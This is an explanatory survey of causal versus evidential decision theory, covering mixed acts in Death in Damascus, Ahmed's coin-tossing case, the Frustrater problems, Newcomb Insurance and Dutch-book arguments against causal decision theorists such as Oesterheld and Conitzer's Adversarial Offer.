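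*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates policies and picks the one with the best expected reward in the worst case it considers possible. In Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is Lewis's threshold for these payoffs. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the matching game. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. Without uncertainty about the environment, its worst-case rule reduces to maximizing expected reward. The agent does well because it pairs each policy with the prediction that the policy would produce.

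## Does tossing a coin defeat the predictor?

An agent that can't decide between Aleppo and Damascus can choose a mixed act, which leaves the choice to a chance device with set probabilities. For example, it could toss a fair coin and go to Aleppo on heads or stay in Damascus on tails. Being undecided is different, though it may involve the same credences. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) gives the example of someone who doesn't know today what she will order for lunch tomorrow. She hasn't chosen a mixed act, because she hasn't chosen to be less certain about her lunch than she could be. This difference matters because a predictor may be able to foresee how someone's indecision will end but not how a coin will land.

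### Harper's chance device

No ordinary act is ratifiable in an unstable problem, but Harper (1986) argued in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that a mixed act, which leaves the choice to a chance device, can be. He treated Death in Damascus as a game against Death, with dying worth −100 and surviving worth 0, and assumed that Death can foresee which mixed act the agent will choose but not how the device will turn out. An agent that gives itself a 60% chance of staying should expect Death to wait in Damascus. This mixture is then worth −60, and the agent would do better to leave for certain. The even mixture is worth −50 wherever Death goes. An agent that chooses it, and thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, has no reason to change its mind.

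Harper also held that an agent should choose only among its ratifiable acts, if it has any. In an example Harper takes from Skyrms, a predictor puts money under three shells. If he predicts that the agent will choose shell 1, he puts ten cents under it. If he predicts shell 2, he puts $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If he predicts shell 3, he puts $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable ordinary act, so without mixed acts Harper's rule would require the agent to choose it, for ten cents. But choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and is worth about $73.

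Reed Richter had made a similar complaint using a game between two partners who expect to choose alike. Each gets 10 if both take the first option and 100 if they choose differently, and each loses 1,000 if both take the second. Richter thought the agent should obviously take the first option, but CDT can't endorse that choice because it isn't ratifiable. Harper replied that if each partner uses a separate device that selects the first option about 92.4% of the time, each can expect 16.8, which is more than the 10 each gets when both take the first option.

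Harper suggested that an agent stuck in a deliberation equilibrium may not need a coin, because it will have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". But the agent's credences at equilibrium can differ from the best mixture. Suppose staying in Damascus is worth 5 more because the agent can visit its mother. The even mixture is still the safest, and guarantees −47.5. Harper says that deliberation also stalls at one half, but if the agent expects Death to match its pick, the two cities look equally good only when its credence in staying is 0.525. An agent that turned this credence into a mixed act would slightly favour Damascus, and a Death who foresaw the bias would wait there.

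### Plommer's objection

All this depends on Death being unable to foresee the device's outcome. Plommer argues that Arntzenius, who also relies on mixed acts, miscalculates their value in cases where the predictor can foresee what the agent will finally do.

Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. If Tom is a cat, a gambler must bet $100 that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, the gambler must bet $100 that Tim is a cat. The gambler always loses, because Tom's species determines both which bet is made and who wins it. Averaging the two bets wrongly suggests that the arrangement is fair, because each bet would be fair on its own.

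The same thing happens on a game show where the host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw the contestant would leave closed. Box A also contains an extra $10. A contestant who is 55% likely to open A values opening either box at $55, and Arntzenius's method gives the mixed act of opening A with 55% probability the same value. But if the host foresaw which box she would actually open, she never gets the $100. She gets $10 the 55% of the time she opens A, so the mixed act is worth $5.50.

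Plommer shows that this holds generally. Let M be a mixed act that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. If the predictor foresees the final act, then

U(M | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(B | B)

U(A | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(A | B)

In an unstable problem, A looks better than B to an agent that expects to do B, so U(A | B) is greater than U(B | B). An agent that has chosen the mixed act M will therefore prefer doing A outright and, by the same reasoning, B outright, so M is no more ratifiable than A or B. In the Psychopath Button, Arntzenius would have Paul press about one time in 22. Plommer calculates that this mixed act is worth about −4.3 to Paul, while pressing and not pressing are each worth 0.

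Plommer still accepts Joyce's view that Paul may do either ordinary act once he has reached equilibrium. He concludes that rationality can't require a ratifiable choice, because none of the options in the problem is ratifiable. Harper would call the case pathological and accept that CDT gives no advice about it.

### Why a causalist won't pay to randomise

Plommer's objection doesn't apply to a coin toss whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. Even then, CDT gives the agent little reason to toss the coin. The toss is worth the average of the acts it might lead to, weighted by their chances, so it can't be worth more than the better of them. Zollman makes this point about standard decision theory in general. If one act is better than another, giving the worse one any chance of being chosen lowers the expected value. If they are equally good, the agent may toss a coin but never has to.

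Some theories do allow a strict preference for randomising, but Zollman finds that it has awkward consequences. In one of his examples, a traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and she judges each itinerary by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose a short connection is worth 1 if her first flight is on time and 0 if it is late, while a long connection is worth 0.2 if the flight is on time and 0.6 if it is late. The lowest expected utility is 0.3 for the short connection, 0.28 for the long one and 0.39 for letting a fair coin decide. She should toss the coin, but once she sees how it landed, her prospects look worse to her than before, and she would rather toss it again.

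A predictor can create other reasons to randomise. Neal argues that randomising may be best when the predictor runs several unreliable simulations of the agent. But for a causalist who thinks that where Death is doesn't depend on the coin, a free toss is no better than going straight to a city, so the causalist should not pay any fee to toss. Arif Ahmed bases an argument against CDT on this in *Dicing with Death* (2014).

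In Ahmed's story, a merchant in Damascus offers to toss a fair coin for a small fee. Heads sends the agent to Aleppo, and tails keeps it in Damascus. Death has foreseen whether the agent will accept the offer, but he can't foresee how the coin will land. Survival is worth 10 and death 0.

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
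| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −fee | 10 − fee | 10 − fee | −fee |

Let d be the agent's credence that Death is in Aleppo. Then

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − d)

U(Damascus) = 10d

U(toss) = 5 − fee

The values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. The toss is worth less than 5 if it costs anything. A causalist will therefore never buy the toss, whatever they believe about Death.

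If Death is right 99% of the time about agents who choose a city, V is 0.1 for either city and 5 − fee for the toss, so an evidentialist will buy the toss at any price below 4.9. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same recommendation in a formal model that also allows Death to toss a coin. The evidentialist also avoids the traveller's problem, because the evidentialist's chance of survival is still one half after seeing how the coin landed.

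Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, consider a causalist agent with no such coin. Its life is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and deliberation leaves it with a credence of 0.5005 that it will stay. They suppose that it then decides by tossing a mental coin with that bias. The mental coin looks random to the agent, but Death knows how it will land, so the agent always dies.

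Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), offer this agent a truly random coin for $1. In the agent's causal calculation, each city is worth $499.50 and the coin $498.50, so it refuses. They take this as a reason to suspect CDT, because the agent is sure that Death will be wherever it goes and yet values each city as though it had about an even chance of surviving there. A causalist can reply that U is not a forecast of how the agent will fare. That is true, but the agent has still refused to pay $1 for a real 50% chance of living.

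### What can Death foresee?

Schwarz responded to Ahmed in a post also titled *Dicing with death*. A causalist that refuses the coin ends its deliberation evenly undecided between the two cities, so something other than its reasons must determine where it goes. Schwarz points out that Ahmed's argument assumes that Death can foresee where it will go, even though he can't foresee how the coin will land. There are four possibilities, with these average payoffs on the usual account of what a causalist would do.

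| What Death can foresee | Causalist | Evidentialist | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | Stays undecided: 5 | Tosses the coin: 5 − fee | CDT |
| Only the coin | Stays undecided: 5 | May go to Aleppo: 0 | CDT |
| Only how indecision ends | Stays undecided: 0 | Tosses the coin: 5 − fee | EDT |
| Both outcomes | Stays undecided: 0 | Does anything: 0 | Neither |

This comparison, which makes Ahmed's case look like an unlucky selection from a set that mostly favours CDT, isn't quite fair to the evidentialist. When Death can't foresee how indecision ends, indecision works as a free chance device. An evidentialist that could use it would value it at 5 and would not need to buy the merchant's coin. CDT does better in the top two rows only because Schwarz gives this device to the causalist and not to the evidentialist. When Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how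 the coin lands, both agents can buy the coin, and only the evidentialist does.

Schwarz doesn't think that a causalist would stay undecided in that case, since indecision would mean certain death. Tossing the coin isn't stable either. An agent that is sure it will toss thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so walking straight to Aleppo would give it the same chance of survival without the fee. This is another problem without an equilibrium, like those with Death's sister, and CDT may not recommend any option.

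To make that result easier to accept, Schwarz supposes that the agent must give up its arms to toss the coin. An agent that is about to do so should notice that it could go straight to Aleppo, with an even chance of living, and keep its arms. He suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that one of the options must be rational and can see that neither city is. The example doesn't seem to help him much, since plenty of people who were otherwise almost certain to die would give up their arms for an even chance of living. Schwarz also allows that if some further rule ranks the unstable options by what each is worth once chosen, tossing the coin ranks highest.

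### Lu's defence of refusing the coin

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, questions whether anyone could reasonably believe that Death has the abilities the story gives him. If the agent can randomise in its head and Death can't foresee the result, the agent has no reason to buy anything from the merchant. It could also toss the penny it would have paid him. So Ahmed needs a Death who can foresee how the agent will break a tie even though the agent can't.

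Lu considers two ways Death might predict the agent's choice. He might fit statistical models to the agent's past behaviour. But the agent has never had an appointment with Death before, and learning of one may change its habits completely. Or he might simulate the agent's thinking, starting from the same beliefs and desires. But the reasoning favours neither city, so the simulation would end up evenly divided between them, just as the agent does, and Death would learn nothing more from it. Lu concludes that the agent has no good reason to think Death will be waiting wherever it goes.

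The argument against simulation assumes that Death can copy the agent's reasoning but not whatever breaks the tie. If a quirk of the agent's brain breaks it, a good enough copy of the brain would break it the same way. Even with such a copy, Death could be unable to predict a coin whose fall depends on the decay of an atom. Death also doesn't have to be extremely accurate for the toss to be worth buying. If he is right with probability a about agents who pick a city, V is 10(1 − a) for either city, and an evidentialist will buy the toss at any price below 10a − 5. At 60% accuracy, that is any price below 1. Someone who had watched many people choose between two cities might be that accurate.

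Lu also tries to explain why buying the coin seems sensible. A footballer is about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced. The footballer has a gadget that will send the ball left or right at random, but using it will leave him with a small scar. If the goalkeeper predicts shots by watching the kicker's face and muscles, the gadget makes his prediction unreliable, and CDT recommends using it. Lu thinks that if the goalkeeper instead makes up his mind when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes, the gadget would only leave a scar. Lu also thinks that people who would buy the merchant's coin are imagining a predictor like the goalkeeper who watches the kicker.

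This may be true of some people. But an evidentialist would use the gadget against either goalkeeper, because kickers who choose a side nearly always fail, even when the goalkeeper's eyes are closed. The comparison shows how a causalist should think about the coin, but it gives the evidentialist no new reason to agree.

### Picking now and picking later

Joyce defends the refusal without questioning the predictor's abilities. Gallow sets out Joyce's argument using a case in which an agent must drink one of two vials. An evil genius has poisoned the vial she predicted the agent would choose, and her predictions are right 60% of the time. For a small fee, the agent can toss a coin to decide, and the genius can't predict how it will land.

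Survival is again worth 10. On Joyce's account, the agent should deliberate until it is evenly divided between the vials. Each vial is then worth 5 and the coin is worth 5 − fee, so the agent rules out the coin. Reasoning can't settle which vial to take, so Joyce says the agent should simply pick one. By "picking" he means selecting among equally good acts in a way that doesn't respond to differences in their utility, and he calls it "inherently arational". The agent can therefore carry through its pick even though whichever vial it reaches for then looks worse.

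Joyce suspects that people who would pay for the coin have a different problem in mind. Suppose the agent must first decide whether to use the coin, and will pick a vial later if it doesn't. Paying would then be rational under CDT, because the agent can foresee the later pick but can't yet make it, and so must evaluate it by how such picks tend to turn out. The later pick has a 60% chance of ending in poison and is worth 4, so the coin is worth buying at any price below 1.

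Gallow can't see why the delay should matter. Picking starts only after rational deliberation has ended, and it has a 60% chance of killing the agent whether the agent picks in a moment or in an hour. He imagines the agent asking CDT what to do once it is evenly divided. CDT tells it to pick. The agent objects that picking will probably kill it. CDT replies that the agent should indeed never arrange to pick later, but may pick now because doing so will lead to a permissible act.

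A causalist can derive both verdicts from the formula for U. When the agent will pick a vial later, it can't now affect whether its pick will match the poison, so the dependency hypotheses include that fact. The agent gives a credence of 0.6 to the hypotheses on which it picks the poisoned vial. When the choice is immediate, the agent can take the left vial now, and its credence that the left vial is poisoned is 0.5. The two cases differ in whether the agent currently controls which vial it drinks. If it could bind itself in advance to drink from the left vial, doing so would be worth 5, and it would again refuse the coin.

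This explains why CDT prefers each vial to the coin, but not why the agent may pick. An agent that picks starts a process that will select a vial for it. If starting that process counts as an act, the agent should value it at 4, as it would a later pick, and should buy the coin instead. Joyce can deny that it is a separate act and say that the agent only drinks from the left vial or the right one, each of which is permissible. But then a delay of one second makes the coin worth paying for, although the chance of drinking poison is the same.

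Causalists already accept that timing matters in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that commits to one box before the prediction helps to cause the prediction. They can't give that explanation here, because the vials are already full in both versions and nothing the agent does affects which one contains the poison. Gallow's objection therefore seems to succeed against Joyce's account of picking. A causalist could still refuse the coin by relying on U alone, but would need some other account of how an evenly divided agent comes to drink from one of the vials.

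### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a similar problem in which the agent can take a guaranteed sum instead of guessing. An envelope contains $40, and two opaque boxes contain $100 between them. The agent may take the envelope or either box. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already arranged the money.

| | Foresaw box A | Foresaw box B | Foresaw envelope |
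|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the causal expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100. At least one box is therefore worth 50 or more, so a causalist never takes the envelope. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and its errors are evenly spread, the evidential expected utility (V) of each box is only 7.5. Spencer and Wells think rationality requires taking the envelope. They rule out tossing a coin between the boxes by supposing that the agent can't randomise or that the Frustrater punishes agents who do.

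They also give an everyday version. A commuter can take one of two highways or a ferry. On any day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but the commuter doesn't know which is which. Commuters tend to think alike, so whichever highway this one chooses will probably be congested. The ferry therefore seems the sensible choice. But this version is weaker than the original, because CDT also recommends the ferry unless the commuter is very confident about which highway is faster.

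Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they have to explain why Newcomb's problem is different. They point out that one-boxers get rich because they nearly always choose in a room with a million dollars in it. Everyone who meets the Frustrater finds the same $140, so those who leave with less didn't have less available to them. The point also counts against Lu, who concedes that causalists who can't randomise will do badly in Ahmed's case but says that, as in Newcomb's problem, this is only because they were given worse options. But in Ahmed's case one of the two cities is always safe, whoever the agent is.

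Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks the envelope is attractive because it is safe. A causalist can accommodate this by adopting a theory of risk developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An agent using it starts with the worst result an act could have, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. Suppose its credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Then each box is worth

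0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

and the envelope, at 40, is better. If the agent keeps deliberating, and the Frustrater is 90% accurate, it ends up indifferent between all three options and about 85% likely to take the envelope. This makes taking the envelope permissible but not compulsory, which is less than Spencer and Wells want. Solomon adds that causalists who think such caution irrational can dismiss the preference for the envelope as a mistake.

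Solomon admits that appealing to risk aversion doesn't help with Ahmed's coin. For an evenly divided agent, tossing the coin carries the same risk of death as choosing either city. The toss halves the agent's chance of dying if it was heading for the city where Death is waiting, but raises that chance from zero to one half if it was heading for the safe one. Solomon thinks it plausible that the agent should be indifferent to a free toss, and finds it reassuring that risk aversion doesn't explain away every objection to CDT.

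Another of Spencer and Wells's cases is harder for the risk-averse causalist. A predictor called the Semi-Frustrater has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expected the agent not to open. The agent opens a box by pressing its button with either hand. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. V is therefore 15 for pressing either button with the right hand and 50 for pressing it with the left. Using the left hand is like tossing Ahmed's coin, because the agent gives up $5 to become unpredictable.

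For each button, using the right hand earns the agent $5 more wherever the money is, so it dominates using the left. Risk aversion doesn't change this. If p is the agent's credence that the money is in a given box, Buchak's formula gives 5 + 100 × r(p) for opening it with the right hand and 100 × r(p) for opening it with the left. Spencer and Wells still think the agent should use its left hand, and they accept that this refutes the dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing.

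They defend two-boxing in another way. On their view, an agent is required to maximise causal expected utility only when that quantity can guide its choice. This requires an option that the agent can know to be best, and would still know to be best on the supposition that it chose that option. Taking both boxes meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, but no option meets it in the Semi-Frustrater. A causalist who keeps the dominance principle instead must use the right hand and expect to average $15, while agents who use the left hand average $50.

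## Can a causal decision theorist be made to lose money?

An agent that uses its right hand against the Semi-Frustrater earns less than it might have, but it still makes money, as does a two-boxer who receives $1,000. A causalist would never pay more than $1,000 to play Newcomb's game, so nobody could profit by offering it to causalists. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a worse problem, in which a causalist chooses to lose money to someone else even though it could have kept what it had.

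### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and she put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about money, and he has no way of randomising that she can't foresee. The table gives his net gain in dollars.

| | Foresaw box 1 | Foresaw box 2 | Foresaw no purchase |
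|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If he buys a box, it has a 25% chance of containing $3, so V is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25. V is 0 if he buys nothing, so an evidentialist does not buy a box.

A causalist looks at what the seller has probably done already. Let p1 and p2 be his credences that she foresaw box 1 and box 2, and p0 his credence that she foresaw no purchase. Then

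U(box 1) = 3(p2 + p0) − 1

U(box 2) = 3(p1 + p0) − 1

The three credences add up to 1, so the two values add up to 1 + 3p0, which is at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 0.50 or more, whatever he believes about the prediction, and he buys that box. On average he loses 25 cents. Once he has paid, he values the box at 75 cents, as the seller does, because his purchase is evidence that it is probably empty.

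The seller can make money with any accuracy above 50%, not just 75%. A causalist will take one of the boxes, so even a seller who guesses at random will be right half the time. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and puts a prize of X dollars in the box she expects him to leave. After the $1 price, one of the boxes then looks worth at least X/2 − 1 dollars to him, which is positive if X is more than 2. She pays out with probability 1/2 − ε, so she makes a profit on average if X is less than 2/(1 − 2ε). Some value of X always meets both conditions. At 51% accuracy, she could offer $2.02 and make about a cent per sale on average.

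### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A causalist might object that a loss "on average" depends on how one calculates the average, and that V and U are two ways to do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore turn the offer into a Dutch book, a series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. They do this by adding a choice before the sale. They don't simply let the buyer return the box for a small fee once he regrets buying it, because if he foresees that he will return it, he may not buy it.

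Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the sale if he pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay. He would lose nothing if he refused to pay on Monday and refused to buy on Tuesday. But a causalist knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty. Refusing on Monday therefore gives him an expected loss of 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents and loses money for certain.

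CDT gives different values on Monday and Tuesday because on Monday the buyer can predict Tuesday's choice but not control it. Joyce's agent would pay for a coin for the same reason if it had to pick a vial later.

The argument assumes that he can't bind himself on Monday. If he could, he would bind himself to buy whichever box then looked better, since the seller has already filled them. He would save the 20 cents but still lose 25 cents on average. The argument also assumes that he foresees what he will do on Tuesday and still trusts the seller's prediction. It doesn't matter which theory he follows on Monday. An evidentialist who expected to become a causalist overnight would also pay, as would a wife who shared the buyer's bank account and knew how he made decisions. Paying is sensible given what he will do on Tuesday, so any mistake is in Tuesday's purchase.

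Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which nobody loses money. The agent must enter one of two rooms. The first pays $35. In the second, the Frustrater offers it an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. Spencer argues that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which it can be sure of getting $40 to one in which every option pays $35. A causalist knows that in the second room it would take a box, and probably the wrong one. On one plausible set of credences, entering that room is worth only $26 to it, so it takes the $35. Spencer thinks this precaution is reasonable, but that a rational agent would never need to protect itself from its own future choice.

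### Can the buyer escape?

If causalists were unpredictable, nobody could set up the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller only needs to predict better than chance. Most people aren't that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with much the same structure. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had won 61% more often than it had lost. A buyer might also be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. It would be strange to defend CDT by saying that such a program can't be following it.

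Giving the buyer a coin does not necessarily protect him. A toss never has a higher U than the better of the two boxes, so CDT allows him to break ties alphabetically, in which case he loses as before. The seller can also put an extra cent in box 1 whatever she predicts, and it is then unclear whether the buyer will ever regard the boxes as equally good.

Some causalists might always toss a coin when they are indifferent. The seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, but then a buyer who thinks she probably predicted one will expect both boxes to be empty and will keep his dollar. So Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that she watches him choose and removes the money if she sees him take out a coin. Tossing it would now cause the boxes to be empty, which makes buying at random worth about −1. A causalist won't do it, so he is back in the original problem. They also describe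 a seller who can't watch him. She fills neither box if she predicts a toss, but the more he doubts that the boxes contain money, the larger she makes the prizes, so at least one box still looks worth more than $1.

Restricting CDT to ratifiable acts doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer has none unless he randomises. If he knows he will take box 1, box 2 looks better. If he knows he will take neither, both are probably full and he should buy one. Letting an unpredictable coin choose between the boxes is ratifiable and earns 50 cents on average. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to use a coin, a buyer who knows he will use one would rather buy nothing, and again no option is ratifiable. He might ask for a way to randomise that hides the fact that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that someone who insists on this might as well say that Newcomb-type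 problems are impossible or don't matter.

A causalist could instead accept the loss and deny that it counts against the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and they think it would be odd to accept those arguments but reject this one. They also consider a defence that appeals to similar changes of mind in Newcomb's problem. A causalist wants to commit to one box before the predictor examines him, but wants both boxes afterwards. If both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would pay to commit to one box before looking, but takes both after looking. The causalist changes his mind because he has lost his influence over the prediction, and the evidentialist because he has learned what is in the boxes, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

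A causalist can answer that one thing does change, since on Tuesday he controls which box he takes. This shows that his two verdicts are consistent. But it is a weak reason to pay 20 cents to avoid an offer he is free to refuse, because the seller made her prediction before either day and he has learned nothing since.

CDT can also be changed so that the buyer keeps his money. Suppose he has more than one probability distribution over the boxes' contents and judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it. If box 1 has only a 25% chance of being full on one distribution, and box 2 does on another, then buying either box is worth −0.25, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this option worth exploring. It shares a drawback with the rule that led Zollman's traveller to keep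 wanting to toss her coin again. If the buyer could pick a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would value doing so at 0.50. Once the coin had landed, he would value buying the selected box at −0.25 and refuse.

### The undecided buyer

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes using the credences the buyer has before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that lets an agent choose only a ratifiable act. The buyer has no ratifiable act, so on this version he should remain undecided.

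The outcome depends on what the seller can predict. If she can predict that he will be undecided but not which box he will buy, each box is as likely to be full as empty. He then makes 50 cents on average, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than the evidentialist, who buys nothing.

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the problem has no equilibrium, like the one with Death's sister. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively still better than buying a box, and if so the difficulty disappears. But he would understand the view that no option here is rationally permitted or forbidden. In that case, a buyer who for some reason expected to buy a box on Tuesday should pay on Monday. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be. It would trouble him if CDT permitted a series of choices that added up to a sure loss, but he doesn't think it permits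 the purchase.

This reply works when the seller can't predict how an undecided buyer will choose, but she often can. The rock-paper-scissors program seems to do well because people who have no reason to prefer one move still choose in patterns. If the buyer is deterministic and she has read his code, she can also look up how he breaks ties.

When she can foresee the outcome, the reply doesn't explain why a causalist should buy nothing. The proof that one box is worth at least 0.50 holds for any credences, including those the buyer has at the end of deliberation, so further thought won't make declining look best to him. Armendt and Joyce would let him deliberate until the boxes are tied and then pick one, and he would lose 25 cents on average. The backup rule that ranks unstable options by V does favor declining. That rule seemed acceptable for Death's sister because the objection to each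 city applied equally to the other. Here the objection to declining is that he would leave two full boxes behind, and that isn't an objection to buying one.

### Newcomb insurance

Some arguments of this kind don't depend on how an undecided agent picks. Ahmed described one, Newcomb Insurance, in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After taking one box or both, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

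| Plan | Foresaw one box | Foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet against | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet on the predictor | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet against | 175 | −25 |

Each plan that includes a bet on the predictor is worse, in both columns, than a plan that includes a bet against it. An agent that used dominance to choose a whole plan would therefore plan to bet against the predictor. But it won't carry out that part of the plan, because once it has taken its boxes, it still thinks the predictor is almost certainly right. At 99% accuracy, betting on the predictor has an expected value of $24, and betting against it −$24.

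An agent that foresees this will expect to bet on the predictor. It should then take one box if it thinks the predictor more likely than not foresaw that choice, and otherwise take both. If it takes both, it is certain to get $25, but it could have been certain to get $75 by taking one box and betting against the predictor.

Ahmed uses the case against the usual argument for two-boxing, which assumes that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would have left it better off. He thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences. In a review of the book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) replies that an agent directly controls only its current act. It controls a sequence indirectly, by choosing each act in turn, so rationality applies to the acts one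 at a time. Schwarz makes a similar point in a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, by comparing the agent's later self to another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

Schwarz also corrects the claim about which plan a causalist would choose. Neither plan that bets against the predictor is ratifiable, because an agent that settles on one will wish it had settled on the other. To get a plan that a causalist could settle on, Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds a coin whose fall the predictor can't foresee. The agent can now plan to let the coin decide how many boxes to take and then bet against the predictor. This is the only ratifiable plan, and it is worth $75 on average. But if the agent makes the two choices separately, and settles on the best equilibrium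 each time, it takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. An agent that can choose a whole plan ends up with less because it can't expect itself to take one box, and the predictor will have foreseen this.

### When the earlier self and the later self agree

The agent in Newcomb Insurance gets less than it could have, but it doesn't lose money. Spencer describes a variation in which it may lose money. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds either $50 or a bill for $50. Taking both boxes and then betting on the predictor loses $15 for certain, while taking only the opaque box and betting against the predictor gains $25 for certain. Suppose the agent thinks that the opaque box is equally likely to hold the money or the bill, and that the predictor is 90% reliable. The table shows what each plan is worth to the agent before and after it takes any boxes.

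| | Bet on the predictor | Bet against |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | −25, then 55 | 25, then 25 |
| Both boxes | −15, then −15 | 35, then −45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows, and the later self does better by betting on the predictor, whichever boxes it has, but together they lose $15. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two stages of one person's life, and Spencer thinks both choices are rational. So although he rejects CDT, he doesn't think a sure loss refutes it.

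Whether a causalist has to suffer this kind of loss depends on which causal theory it follows. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses another of Ahmed's two-stage cases. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor foresaw it and wins $1 if not. The agent may then bet that the predictor was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses and bets loses 50 cents for certain. Pressing seems to be one equilibrium, but not pressing is another, and an agent that doesn't press expects to gain 50 cents. Schwarz thinks the agent should settle on the better equilibrium whatever it believed at the start, which avoids the sure loss. A causalist who allows any equilibrium may have to permit that loss. But Schwarz's solution ranks equilibria by what they are worth to an agent in them, which is the evidential step that caused trouble for Arntzenius.

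The comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't help with Spencer's two rooms. If the agent thinks each of the Frustrater's boxes equally likely to hold the $100, its earlier and later selves agree that entering the second room is worth $50 if it then takes a box and $40 if it takes the envelope, both more than $35. The comparison doesn't help with the opt-out either. If the buyer thinks the two boxes equally likely to be full, then on both days he values refusing to pay and then buying box 1 at 0.50, refusing and then buying nothing at 0, and paying at −0.20. He still pays, even though his two selves want the same thing and rank the plans in the same order.

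He pays because he evaluates his own purchase in two ways, depending on whether he is making it now or predicting it. Ahmed blames CDT's treatment of evidence for this. He observes in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that a causalist ignores what its act indicates about things the act doesn't affect, but must take that evidence into account in later decisions. Abram Demski uses this difference to make a causalist lose money in Death in Damascus. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post that he later replaced with a revised argument, the agent can make a side bet when it chooses a city. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. A causalist who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values the bet at 0.5 and accepts. Once it has chosen a city, it is sure that Death is there, so it will accept 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of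 3 cancel out, so it loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

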